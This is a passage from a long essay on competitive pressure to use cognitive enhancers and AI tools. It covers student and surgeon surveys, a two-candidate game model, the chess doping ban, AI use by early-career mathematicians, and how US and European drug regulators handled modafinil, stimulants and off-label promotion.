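Students outside the US report much the same motives as US college students. In French-speaking Belgium, 76.1% of those who misused stimulants wanted to concentrate better and 50.7% wanted to stay awake and study longer. Sharif and colleagues describe interviews in which British students mentioned pressure from university and a wish to get more done. In one study they reviewed, women were more likely to say they took enhancers because friends did, while men were more likely to say they wanted to experiment or study for longer.

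These answers don't show whether anyone is using a drug unwillingly. A student who enjoys long hours in the library will tick "to concentrate", and so will one who hates taking Ritalin but fears coming last in the class.

Surveys of stress come a little closer to measuring pressure. *To Dope or Not to Dope* (Maier, Liechti and colleagues, 2013), an earlier survey of Swiss students, found more use among those who reported higher stress. Franke and colleagues asked surgeons to rate the pressure to perform at work from 0 to 5. Each extra point was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of using drugs for enhancement, which would raise a 9% chance of use to nearly 12%, but the lower end of the confidence interval was barely above no difference. The surgeons' working hours had no significant association with drug use.

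If that pattern is real, shortening hospital shifts alone might not reduce drug use much. But the survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show that pressure caused anyone to take a drug. Ambitious surgeons might be both more willing to take drugs and more likely to feel pressured. Higher earners also reported more use.

Singh and colleagues found that students who knew of others using the drugs were more likely to use them. Competitive pressure could explain this, but so could access to the drugs. In French-speaking Belgium, friends and acquaintances among fellow students were the main source of misused stimulants. A student who gets pills from a classmate knows someone who has them, whether or not the classmate's example put any pressure on them.

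Other surveys cover pressure more directly, but mostly through respondents' predictions. Of the Swiss students in the 2015 survey, 48% agreed that unregulated access would increase the pressure to use enhancers. In Nature's poll, a third of respondents said they would feel pressure to give the drugs to their children if other children at school took them, even though 86% wanted to restrict their use by healthy children under 16. These answers show that many people expect pressure, but not how many have acted on it. Racine, Sattler and Boehlen (2021), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, include indirect coercion to take drugs "to not fall behind" among the social effects that researchers still need to study.

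### How "everyone is doing it" spread

People may feel pressure to use enhancement drugs because they wrongly believe their rivals do, and early estimates of use gave them some reason to believe it. *Smart Drugs “As Common As Coffee”* (Partridge, Bell and colleagues, 2011) analysed 142 newspaper articles on the drugs from 2008 to 2010. Of the 124 that mentioned how many people used them, 94% described use as common, increasing or both. *Nature*'s poll was the most common source, with 28 mentions, and one article applied its result to all the world's professional scientists.

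Other articles picked out extreme results. Fifteen reported that up to a quarter of students at some US universities used the drugs. That figure probably came from a study of 119 colleges, in which one college had a rate of 25% and the median was 3%. Nine articles reported a rate of 16%, which Partridge and colleagues trace to a single college where students had been asked about taking Ritalin for fun.

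Academics were partly responsible, since commentaries in scientific journals had also called the practice widespread. In one case the evidence was circular. The Cambridge student newspaper *Varsity* ran stories about smart drugs in 2009, then polled 1,000 students and reported that one in ten took drugs to help them study. Newspapers repeated the figure, and a scientific paper later cited it as evidence that use was common.

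Press coverage led some readers to consider taking the drugs. Baker, in *Prescription for Genius*, a magazine article that repeated *Nature*'s 20% figure, quoted a psychiatrist who wondered how long he could resist modafinil while his colleagues used it to work extra hours. Partridge and colleagues found students who said that press reports had first interested them in the drugs. One student thought the drugs "sounded great" after reading an article that criticised them.

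Students still greatly overestimate how many others take the drugs. Derickx, van Roozendaal and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome and process evaluation of a social norms approach intervention*, found that 6.8% of students surveyed at the University of Antwerp had ever taken stimulants to study. On average, students guessed 37%. Part of that gap arises because a guess about a figure near 7% can be 50 points too high but at most 7 points too low. Even so, a fivefold overestimate is large enough to matter if students base their own choices on what they think others do.

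The team then tested whether correcting the belief would reduce use. From December 2022 to April 2023, Antwerp ran social media advertisements telling students, for example, that 93% of students had never used stimulants to study. Students at Ghent University served as the comparison group. The average guess fell from 36.5% to 33.0% in Antwerp and did not change in Ghent. Use in the past year rose at both universities, from 4.7% to 7.2% in Antwerp and from 4.3% to 5.7% in Ghent, and the difference between the increases could easily be due to chance.

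The campaign was a weak test of whether false beliefs drive drug use. Fewer than one in five Antwerp students who answered the question had seen it, and the average student still overestimated use about fivefold. Derickx and colleagues also asked about use over the past 12 months, and much of that period came before the campaign. The results do show that a few advertisements are unlikely to undo the impression that everyone takes the drugs. Of the students who had seen the campaign, 16% came away thinking that use was more common than they had believed.

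### AI use at work

The claim that most people use AI can be true, but it can mislead employees about how often their colleagues use it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reported that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and only 16% used it daily.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. The overall figure is lower than Gallup's but doesn't contradict it, because the Census Bureau figure counts businesses and Gallup's counts people. If one firm with 70 staff uses AI and three firms with ten staff each do not, a quarter of the firms use it but 70% of the staff work for a firm that does. A business may also answer "no" because it doesn't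 know that its employees use AI.

These numbers could mislead people as the drug figures did. A report about software companies could make AI use seem nearly universal, much as the college with a 25% rate made Adderall use seem common everywhere. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to ask employees how many of their colleagues they think use AI every day, then compare those guesses with the colleagues' own answers. Researchers can't determine this from Gallup's or the Census Bureau's figures, nor can they tell how many people use AI reluctantly.

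Some people need no pressure to use AI, like the programmers who turned down METR's second trial rather than do half their work without it. Others, like many of the pupils in Tennessee, ignore a tool that their school provides. Counting accounts or licences would not distinguish between these two groups.

People who take drugs without a prescription have reason to deny it, so direct questions usually give too low a figure. A student whose teacher forbids AI has the same reason to deny using it, but an employee whose manager wants everyone to use AI may overstate their use. If an employer asks staff by name how often they use AI, the answers could be too high or too low, depending on what staff think the employer wants to hear.

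Randomised response would help in both cases, and it can measure pressure as well as use. Suppose a company uses the surgeons' birthday rule to ask 1,000 employees whether, in the past month, they used AI on a task only because they feared the consequences of not using it. If 364 people answer "yes", about 163 of them would be answering the birthday question. The other 201 would come from the roughly 671 people who got the AI question, so about 30% of the staff had used AI for that reason.

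### Questions that separate choice from pressure

A survey that asks only "Do you feel pressure to use AI?" would mix an order from a manager, the hope of a promotion and worry about a faster colleague. Asking about each separately can distinguish them, and the same questions work equally well for modafinil.

| Question | What a "yes" suggests |
|---|---|
| Would you use it even if nobody required it, rewarded it or used it themselves? | Free choice |
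| Has anyone with authority over you told you to use it? | Direct coercion |
| Would refusing cost you a job, promotion, grade or place? | Conditional pressure |
| Would you stop if you knew that your colleagues or classmates had stopped? | Competitive pressure |

The first question has to be asked separately from the others, because a person can be required to use a tool and still like it. The third needs a follow-up about what happened to someone who refused, since people may fear a penalty that nobody has ever imposed. After the fourth, the researcher should ask how many colleagues or classmates the person thinks use the enhancer. If the guess is far too high, part of the pressure comes from overestimating how many others use it.

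Surveys of the pressure to use should include non-users. Someone who refuses modafinil and loses a night-shift job has felt the pressure more sharply than a colleague who takes it without minding, but a survey of users alone would leave out the person who refused.

Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 employees use an AI assistant, and 400 of them would use it without any pressure. Of the other 200, 40 use it because they were ordered to, 70 because they fear losing a promotion, and 90 only because their colleagues do. If the company barred managers from requiring or rewarding the assistant's use, up to 110 of these reluctant users could stop. The other 90 would still be competing with the 400 who use it willingly.

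## Deciding whether competition justifies a rule

A rule to help employees who use an AI assistant only to keep up with colleagues would also have to restrict those colleagues, including the ones who like the tool. The usual argument for such a rule is that competition can lead people to make choices that leave everyone worse off, which economists call a collective action problem. An enhancer creates this problem only under certain conditions.

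### A game with two candidates

Suppose two equally good candidates compete for a job worth 100 to each, and the price, side effects and lost sleep from using an enhancer amount to a loss of 10. If neither uses it, each has a 50% chance of getting the job and expects 50. If only one uses it, that candidate has a 75% chance and expects 65 after subtracting the loss, while the other expects 25. If both use it, each has a 50% chance again but expects only 40.

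Using the enhancer raises a candidate's expected result whatever the rival does, from 50 to 65 if the rival abstains and from 25 to 40 if the rival also uses it. Both candidates therefore use it, and each has an expected result 10 lower than if neither had. A promise to abstain would be unreliable, because either candidate could gain 15 by breaking it.

The benefit in this game is positional, meaning that it comes from doing better than others and disappears when everyone has it. If the enhancer also improved each user's own work by an amount worth 15, regardless of who got the job, two users would expect 55 each. The trap would then disappear, and a ban would leave each of them 5 worse off. If the enhancer did nothing but both candidates believed it worked, both would take it, their odds would stay at 50%, and each would end up 10 worse off.

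| What the enhancer does | Neither uses it | Only one uses it | Both use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the user's chance of winning | 50 each | User 65, rival 25 | 40 each |
| Also adds 15 to the user's own output | 50 each | User 80, rival 25 | 55 each |
| Nothing | 50 each | User 40, rival 50 | 40 each |

The trap exists when an enhancer's drawbacks outweigh its real gain but not its real and positional gains combined. The case for a rule therefore depends on how much of the benefit is positional rather than real. If the enhancer does nothing, accurate information would be a better remedy than a ban, since candidates who knew it didn't work would stop using it.

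The drugs probably give a lone user a much smaller chance of winning than the 75% in the game. If scores follow a bell curve and nobody knows in advance which candidate is stronger, methylphenidate's average laboratory gain would make that chance about 56%, an advantage worth 6, which is less than the cost of 10. The average gain from AI would raise the chance to about 65%, an advantage worth 15. These figures assume that the gains carry over to the contest. A small advantage can still be tempting when the prize is large, and a permanent job may be worth far more than ten times the cost of a pill and a bad night. But false beliefs about the drugs could account for much of the pressure to take them.

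### Permitting, restricting, taxing or waiting

In a 2008 *Nature* article, Greely and colleagues supported responsible use of cognitive enhancement drugs by healthy adults. They also called for research into the risks and benefits, and for policies to prevent coercion and limit unfairness. This permissive position suits a drug whose real benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but policies against coercion don't relieve competitive pressure.

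Maslen and colleagues point out that states allow dangerous sports and cosmetic surgery because people may decide for themselves whether the risks are worth taking. The comparison works less well for a positional drug. A climber who risks a fall doesn't usually put pressure on anyone else to climb, but a candidate who takes the drug in the game puts pressure on an abstaining rival by cutting the rival's chance from 50% to 25%.

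The case for restriction rests partly on the risk of addiction. Heinz, Kipke and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive neuroenhancement*, object that supporters of enhancement often assume the drugs work and have no side effects. They argue that addiction may be an unavoidable risk, because the brain mechanisms behind learning and memory are closely connected to those behind addiction. They think only thorough research could rule this out, and they doubt that it would be ethical.

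If they are right, the harm from taking the drug in the game isn't the same for everyone. An average harm of 10 could mean that 19 users lose 5 each and one, who becomes dependent, loses 105. Candidates who feel sure they will be among the 19 will take the drug too readily. This is a good reason to control amphetamine strictly, and a weaker reason to control modafinil, which worries doctors less. But if the risk of addiction also rules out the research, no one could ever gather the evidence needed to lift the restriction.

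The philosopher Veljko Dubljević has proposed a middle course, in which healthy adults could get some of the drugs legally but taxes, fees and licensing conditions would discourage use. In the game, a tax of 16 would be enough to deter both candidates. A lone user would expect 49 instead of 65, and a candidate facing a user would expect 24 with the drug and 25 without it. Neither would take the drug, so neither would pay the tax. A tax of 5 would leave the candidates worse off than no tax, because both would still take the drug and each would expect only 35.

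Taxes also deter poor people more than rich ones. If 16 is a lot of money to one candidate and little to the other, only the richer candidate will use the drug, and the tax will create the unequal contest it was meant to prevent.

Elfferich (2021), in *Social Justice Theories as the Basis for Public Policy*, criticises proposals for economic disincentives for concentrating on the drugs' harms. She is concerned about healthy people with low cognitive ability, who might finish school rather than drop out if they had a better memory. Regulators approve drugs only for illnesses, so the present rules don't seem to give this group access. Maslen and colleagues describe a scheme that would make the drugs easiest to get for those who are worst off. If weak performers gain most from the drugs, such a scheme could narrow differences in ability, though it wouldn't remove the other advantages of wealth.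 However, trial results conflict on whether weak performers gain most, so it is too early to base a subsidy on that assumption.

### The ban in chess

The World Chess Federation (FIDE) banned Ritalin, Adderall and modafinil without waiting for evidence that they help elite players. It monitors caffeine but does not ban it. At the 2008 Chess Olympiad in Dresden, officials asked the grandmaster Vassily Ivanchuk for a urine sample after he lost to Gata Kamsky. Ivanchuk stormed out, and the officials treated his refusal as confirmation of doping.

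Mihailov and Savulescu report that another grandmaster, Alexei Shirov, then accused FIDE of imposing the rules just to have chess recognised as an Olympic sport. FIDE's president replied that chess needed protection from cheating, and that research had identified substances that could affect a player's mental performance.

Mihailov and Savulescu consider the chess ban premature. In endurance sports, researchers have tested doping on trained athletes doing their own sport. In one study, the hormone EPO, which helps the blood carry more oxygen, improved running performance by about 6%. No comparable trial exists for elite chess players. Mihailov and Savulescu would accept a ban if placebo-controlled trials on such players showed larger gains than those from caffeine and naps. Until then they recommend monitoring, because a ban creates a "culture of suspicion" in which innocent players are blamed.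 They make the same objection to Duke University's ban on enhancement drugs.

The warning about suspicion is persuasive, but Mihailov and Savulescu may be asking for too much evidence of a benefit. Any advantage from a drug in a chess tournament is almost purely positional, since two opponents who both take modafinil can't both win. If the drug works, the case for a ban is stronger in chess than in medicine, where patients might also benefit. If it doesn't work, players who take it because they think it does are risking their health for nothing, and a ban might protect them. Mihailov and Savulescu also describe the drugs as no more dangerous than caffeine, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about abuse and addiction on Ritalin's label.

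### Competition in research mathematics

Young mathematicians compete for a limited number of permanent jobs, and hiring committees judge them largely by their publications. AI can now help them publish much faster. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

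One respondent, a mathematician, described almost exactly the trap in the game. They would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics but felt pressure to keep up with people who did. They would strictly follow a field-wide agreement on its use if one existed. Another respondent avoided AI to learn to solve problems, but had fewer publications than students who used it and worried about losing jobs to them.

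More than half of those who used AI for research did not enjoy it, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey of MIT's mathematics department. The report adds that about 17% of respondents subscribed to a $200-a-month plan, and attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind. That explanation is plausible, but people also pay for tools they dislike because the tools work. The survey can't show how common reluctant use is, because it spread through departmental email lists and word of mouth. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal "temperature check" rather than rigorous research.

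Other respondents said AI helped them understand papers, find known results and spot errors in their own writing. One reported stronger results as well as faster work. Proving a theorem also differs from winning a chess game because other people can use the theorem. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. He sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

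The public can therefore benefit even when both candidates lose. Suppose that, apart from the job, each candidate's use of AI brings a gain of 3 to that candidate and 12 to the public. If both use it, each expects 43, which is 7 less than if neither did. A ban would leave the two candidates better off by 14 in total, but the public worse off by 24. A ban would therefore be the wrong response, even though the candidates would have a fair complaint.

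That calculation depends on what counts as a benefit to everyone else. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration criticising AI companies for using famous problems as a benchmark. The declaration, posted by Tao (2026) as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, says that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. It warns that mass-producing true or false statements could damage how mathematicians develop ideas and train students. It accepts that AI could also speed up genuine understanding, and doesn't propose a specific rule.

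In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before. They came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb fully. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's results in the same way.

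Both arguments apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced the proof with the company's model Claude in November 2026. It first appeared as about 17 million lines of computer code, and computers confirmed that it was correct before mathematicians understood why it worked. The proof adds to knowledge, but understanding it depends on people having the time and incentive to study it. A hiring system that rewards only new theorems gives young mathematicians little of either.

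### Bans and disclosure

A ban on AI would relieve competitive pressure only if rivals obeyed it. FIDE can test urine for modafinil, but a journal has no comparable test for whether the idea behind a proof came from AI. A ban on academics using AI also wouldn't bind AI companies, and OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems in October 2026. A doctoral student who obeyed the ban could still see an AI company solve their thesis problem first.

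*Math after AI* (2026) adds that anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics can't refuse discoveries made with AI. It concludes that AI-free mathematics isn't viable as an academic field, although recreational and competitive mathematics can have different standards. This distinction applies to the game, because a competition can forbid AI without depriving the public of a theorem.

Disclosure keeps the discoveries and tells readers how the authors made them. It has become much more common. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported in November that about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions. We can't tell from these figures how much AI use has grown, because authors may also have become more willing to admit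 it.

Many authors still don't say whether they used AI. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked 152 new papers in two fields in mid-September. Of these, 34.9% reported using AI for the mathematics, 5.3% reported other uses, 3.9% reported no use, and 55.9% had no statement. When he wrote to the authors, several promised to add one, but some refused to name the model they had used. The publisher Springer plans to make statements compulsory for new submissions by the end of the year.

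Requiring people to disclose AI use is of little use if nobody enforces it. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that required authors to disclose AI use. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected, and at least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were poor work that relied heavily on AI. One of these got good scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages but not the empty proofs later in the paper. The rule was vague, authors who broke it were rarely penalised, and few honest authors gave enough detail to be useful. Kretschmer still supports disclosure, but wants journals and conferences to demand much more of it.

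Even honest disclosure doesn't relieve competitive pressure if hiring committees give the papers full credit. If committees give them less credit, authors have a reason to lie. Suppose disclosure cuts a lone user's chance of the job from 75% to 55%. An honest user would expect 45, so using AI would no longer be worthwhile, but someone who hid it would still expect 65. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues' survey doubted that people were truthful about how much they used AI. Another, who had found AI useless, feared that readers would assume all authors used it unless they could show otherwise. If readers do assume this, a mathematician who has done nothing wrong may, like Ivanchuk, have to prove it.

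### Equal access and changed contests

Equal access removes one kind of unfairness, but it doesn't stop competition from leaving both candidates worse off. If only one candidate can afford the enhancer, that candidate expects 65 and the other expects 25. If both use it, each expects 40, compared with 50 if neither did. The better argument for equal access is that it spreads an enhancer's real gains. Greely and colleagues suggested offering the drugs free to everyone sitting an examination, which would make more sense if the drugs helped students learn than if they only changed who came top.

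Access to AI in mathematics is unequal now. Of the 181 survey respondents who said how they paid for a subscription, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves. Departments or universities provided access for 23%, advisers or research groups for 20%, and AI companies gave free access to 12%. Some respondents named more than one source. One respondent feared that the job market would become a "class struggle" between those who could afford the strongest models and those who couldn't.

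The Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, has started a $15 million scheme to help mathematicians adapt to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are contributing money, tools and computing power. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 031* of a newsletter on AI in science that the two companies are helping to fund work on the standards for judging their own products. Researchers may also come to depend on free access, which could end if a company changes its terms. Universities could reduce that risk by paying for access themselves and letting researchers choose between suppliers.

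Changing the contest addresses the cause of the pressure more directly. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose in *Mathematics of the Future* that departments judge applicants partly on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work, rather than on papers alone. In the game, using the enhancer is no longer worthwhile once a lone user's chance of winning falls below 60%, because the advantage is then worth less than the cost of 10. A department therefore only has to make the advantage from AI small enough, without eliminating AI's influence on hiring or finding out who used it, and people could still use AI for its real benefits.

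New criteria also have problems. Interviews can favour confident, fluent speakers over better mathematicians, and applicants can use AI to rehearse their answers. A committee with hundreds of applications can't examine everyone in person, so it may still use publication lists to decide whom to interview, which would keep up the pressure to publish. Departments could reduce that pressure by asking each applicant for only three papers and a recorded explanation of one. A twentieth paper would then add little to an application, although AI could still improve the three submitted. Many departments would have to make this change together, because applicants would still need long publication lists for the departments that hadn't.

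## How drug regulators separated treatment from enhancement

A government that wants to permit, tax or forbid an enhancer has to say which products and uses the rule covers. Drug regulators mostly avoided this by writing detailed rules for treating illness and very few for enhancement. Enhancement came to mean any use of a medicine outside its approved uses. This gave companies, doctors and patients a reason to describe ordinary tiredness and distraction as symptoms.

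### Approval for a named condition

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US must tell the FDA what condition the drug is for. It runs controlled trials in people with that condition, and the FDA decides whether the drug is safe and effective for that use. If it is, the label gives directions for that use. The Department of Justice's *Information* (2008), which set out a criminal charge against modafinil's maker, Cephalon, explains that nobody can write adequate directions for a use that such trials have not supported.

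The FDA approves drugs for specific uses because whether a drug's benefits justify its risks depends on who takes it and why. Modafinil can cause a dangerous rash whether or not the person taking it has narcolepsy. That risk may be reasonable for someone who falls asleep in the middle of conversations, but not for a rested lawyer hoping for a slightly better memory.

A company could in principle seek approval to sell a drug for enhancement. The FDA approved the contraceptive pill in 1960 and Botox for frown lines in 2002, and neither use treats an illness. But a maker of modafinil has little reason to try. A trial large enough to detect the drug's small average effect in healthy people would be expensive, and it might show that the drug barely works. Insurers would be unlikely to cover its use for enhancement. Some healthy people already take the drug, so the company can profit from their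 use without testing whether it helps them.

### Amphetamine, from open sale to strict control

Amphetamine reached the public before most of these rules existed. In the early 1930s the US company Smith, Kline and French began selling the Benzedrine inhaler, a decongestant that didn't require a prescription. Tablets followed later in the decade. British and American forces gave them to tired airmen during the Second World War, and doctors later prescribed amphetamine widely for low mood and weight loss.

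The US government tightened control of amphetamine in stages. In 1959 the FDA began to require a prescription for inhalers containing the drug, which some people broke open to swallow the contents. A 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The FDA then reviewed older drugs and cut amphetamine's approved uses to narcolepsy, hyperactivity in children and short-term weight loss.

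The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorted drugs that people might abuse into five schedules. In 1971 officials moved amphetamine and methylphenidate to Schedule II, the strictest one for drugs that doctors may ordinarily prescribe. Pharmacies can't refill Schedule II prescriptions, and the government limits annual production of each drug. Modafinil is in Schedule IV, which allows refills.

Officials designed these controls to reduce addiction and abuse, and the controls treat a student who buys amphetamine to revise much like one who buys it for a party. They also allowed medical use to grow as doctors diagnosed more ADHD. Newsome notes in *ADHD Undone* that amphetamine is the leading stimulant in the US but that doctors in other countries rarely prescribe it.

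### How shift work disorder widened the market for modafinil

The FDA approved modafinil in 1998 for daytime sleepiness caused by narcolepsy. Few people have narcolepsy, and Cephalon's brand, Provigil, was already the most-used drug for it, so the company needed other customers. According to the Department of Justice's *Government's Memorandum for Entry of Plea and Sentencing*, Cephalon applied in December 2002 to extend the label to excessive sleepiness regardless of the underlying condition. In January 2004 the FDA added only sleepiness associated with obstructive sleep apnoea and with shift work sleep disorder, now called shift work disorder.

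In sleep apnoea, modafinil is meant for patients who stay sleepy despite treatment for the blocked airway. *The Role of Pharmacotherapy for Excessive Daytime Sleepiness in OSA*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with 305 such patients. After 12 weeks, their scores on a 24-point sleepiness questionnaire had fallen by 4.5 points on modafinil and 1.8 on placebo. Modafinil also increased how long they could stay awake in a test by about two minutes.

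Shift work disorder is harder to separate from ordinary life. People who have it are very sleepy when they work at night and can't sleep properly during the day. Sleep specialists had listed the condition since 1990, so Cephalon did not invent it. But *Pharmacological interventions for sleepiness and sleep disturbances caused by shift work* (Liira, Verbeek and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the serious form of a disturbance that shift work causes generally. Doctors therefore have to decide how sleepy a night worker must be before the sleepiness counts as a disorder.

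*Armodafinil for treatment of excessive sleepiness associated with shift work disorder* (2009), a trial of a closely related drug, shows where one group of researchers drew that line. Its 254 participants had been excessively sleepy on night shifts for at least three months. They fell asleep within six minutes on average when given a chance to nap in a laboratory, and during the day they slept for no more than 87.5% of their time in bed, or seven hours out of eight. A nurse who averaged seven minutes to fall asleep would have been excluded despite being almost as tired.

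The FDA approved modafinil for shift-work sleep disorder based partly on a trial that Cephalon supported. In *Modafinil for excessive sleepiness associated with shift-work sleep disorder*, Czeisler, Walsh and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 209 patients to take either 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo before each night shift for three months. Patients had to work at least five nights a month, three of them in a row. NEJM Clinician reports that symptoms improved at least minimally in 74% of patients on modafinil and 36% on placebo.

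The measured gains were smaller than those percentages might suggest. When they tried to fall asleep during the night, patients on modafinil took 1.7 minutes longer than they had before treatment, and patients on placebo took 0.3 minutes longer. Patients on modafinil had fewer lapses of attention, and 29% of them reported an accident or near-accident on the way home, compared with 54% on placebo. That difference could matter a great deal, although it relies on patients' own reports. Czeisler and colleagues called the improvement in performance small but significant, and said the remaining sleepiness showed a need for better treatments.

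Charles Czeisler, who led the trial, told United Press International that these patients were as sleepy as people with narcolepsy. About one night worker in ten has severe sleepiness on the job, according to a summary of the paper. Refusing these workers help because their hours caused the sleepiness would be harsh.

The diagnosis still changes how people see the problem. Someone with narcolepsy is ill whatever hours they work, whereas many night workers would recover if they moved to the day shift. A prescription treats the worker without changing the rota. In EHS Today's *Study*, a news report on the trial, Czeisler said that medication was only one part of treatment and that scheduling, lighting and working conditions could also have a big effect. The FDA can approve a tablet but not a better rota, and no company would profit from testing a rota as it would from testing a drug.

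### Why European regulators reached a different answer

Companies began selling modafinil in Europe in 1992. In 2007 a European safety committee became concerned about psychiatric disorders and severe skin reactions, including the potentially fatal Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in people who took it. Stronger warnings followed. The UK regulator asked for a full review in May 2009, and the responsible committee gave its opinion in July 2010, as the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on the review of medicines containing modafinil* (2010) recounts.

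The committee examined the trials for each condition separately. It found that modafinil worked for narcolepsy and that the benefits outweighed the risks. It found the evidence of benefit too weak to justify the same risks for sleep apnoea, shift work disorder and idiopathic hypersomnia (excessive sleepiness with no known cause), so it recommended removing all three from the approved uses. It also advised against giving modafinil to children, who seemed more likely to have severe skin reactions, or to people with an irregular heartbeat or uncontrolled high blood pressure.

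The European committee had safety reports that the FDA lacked when it approved the wider uses in 2004. Those reports can't fully explain the disagreement, because the FDA has kept those uses on the label since. The agencies also seem to have judged the benefit differently. A small improvement in a patient who remains sleepy can be seen as a success or as too little to justify the risk of a life-threatening rash. After 2010, modafinil was approved for shift work disorder in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

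Off-label use and the potential for abuse were among the reasons for the review. The press release (European Medicines Agency, 2010) mentions reports of people taking modafinil for "performance enhancement", but says the data did not allow firm recommendations about that risk. The agency asked companies to study why family doctors prescribed the drug and to keep monitoring abuse, and it planned to analyse data on misuse by students. It treated enhancement only as a safety problem and did not ask anyone to find out whether the drug helped those students.

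### Why doctors could prescribe what Cephalon could not promote

US law controls how companies promote drugs partly through the label, which must give adequate directions for every use the company intends. If a sales representative tells a psychiatrist that Provigil relieves fatigue, treating fatigue becomes an intended use, but the label has no directions for it because the FDA has not approved that use. The drug is then "misbranded", even though the tablets are unchanged, and the company commits an offence by shipping it to other states.

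The psychiatrist may still prescribe Provigil for fatigue because Congress gave the FDA power over the companies that sell drugs, while the states license doctors. Leaving doctors some freedom also makes sense because research can move faster than approval, and many children and people with rare diseases have no approved drug for their condition. A doctor can examine the patient and is responsible for the decision, whereas a company has a financial interest in selling more tablets.

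Cephalon tried to use that freedom to widen its market. The Department of Justice quotes a company plan to make Provigil a "drug of choice for fatigue". Sales representatives turned from neurologists, who treat narcolepsy, to psychiatrists. Cephalon set sales targets that representatives could generally reach only by selling off-label, and it flew doctors to lavish resorts to hear about unapproved uses. Because insurers often refused to pay for those uses, representatives coached doctors on what to write down, such as the code for idiopathic hypersomnia when they prescribed Provigil for fatigue.

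In January 2002 the FDA ordered Cephalon to stop distributing materials that promoted Provigil for tiredness, low energy and fatigue. The company withdrew the materials, but its representatives kept promoting the drug for those symptoms in person. That November, a manager who had observed one representative praised how they told a psychiatrist about Provigil's move from narcolepsy to other areas. The FDA sent another warning in February 2007 about a promotional piece that linked the drug to fatigue and inattentiveness.

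Former employees had meanwhile sued under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. In September 2008 Cephalon agreed to plead guilty to one misdemeanour and pay $425 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Biopharmaceutical Company, Cephalon, to Pay $425 Million & Enter Plea* (2008). The payment included $50 million to settle the criminal case and $375 million to settle claims that public insurance schemes had paid for unapproved uses. Prosecutors alleged that the promotion lasted until at least 2006, but Cephalon admitted only to conduct between January and October 2001. It also accepted five years of supervision, which required it to publish its payments to doctors.

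The settlement amount covered the promotion of two drugs besides modafinil. Gabitril, an epilepsy drug, was associated with seizures in people without epilepsy. Prosecutors described Actiq, an opioid lollipop for cancer pain, as 80 to 100 times more powerful than morphine. Modafinil was probably the least dangerous of the three.

Provigil's annual sales rose from $146.2 million in 2001 to $691.7 million in 2006. The whole settlement, which covered other drugs too, equaled about 61% of Provigil's 2006 sales. Some of the growth came from approved uses, including the two added in 2004, and we can't tell from the totals how much the promotion caused. But a penalty of that size, six years after the first order to stop, might not deter a company that expected similar growth.

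The ban on off-label promotion has since weakened. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a sales representative who had promoted Xyrem, another narcolepsy drug, for unapproved uses. The court held that the government could not punish him simply for speech promoting a lawful use. Companies still can't mislead doctors, but prosecutors have to be more careful when the claims are true.

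### Diagnosis, sharing and online prescribing

A healthy person who wants a stimulant can try to get an ADHD diagnosis. Doctors diagnose ADHD from a person's history and behaviour, since no blood test or scan can confirm it. A student who describes losing track of lectures and leaving essays until the last night may have ADHD, may be exaggerating, or may be mistaking boredom for illness. As the data on American children showed, the proportion who meet the criteria also depends heavily on how strictly researchers apply them.

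Other users get the drugs from friends who have a prescription. Giving Adderall to a classmate is a crime in the US, but officials can't realistically monitor what every patient does with their pills.

Online prescribing made a diagnosis much easier to get. In 2008 Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act, named after an 18-year-old who died from an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had obtained online through a doctor who had never examined him. The act generally requires doctors to meet a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug online. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) relaxed that requirement in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and companies soon offered ADHD treatment by subscription.

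One of them, Cerebral, began letting its clinicians prescribe stimulants in February 2021. The Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million* reports that the company then wanted 95% of patients on its medication plans to get a prescription after their first 30-minute visit, although it had no medical basis for that figure. The company also planned to raise the share of patients with ADHD and no other condition who got stimulants to at or near 100%. It considered disciplining clinicians who fell short.

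Cerebral stopped prescribing controlled drugs in October 2022. In November 2024 it agreed to give up about $3.65 million as part of a deal to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors set a further fine of $2.92 million but deferred it because the company could not pay.

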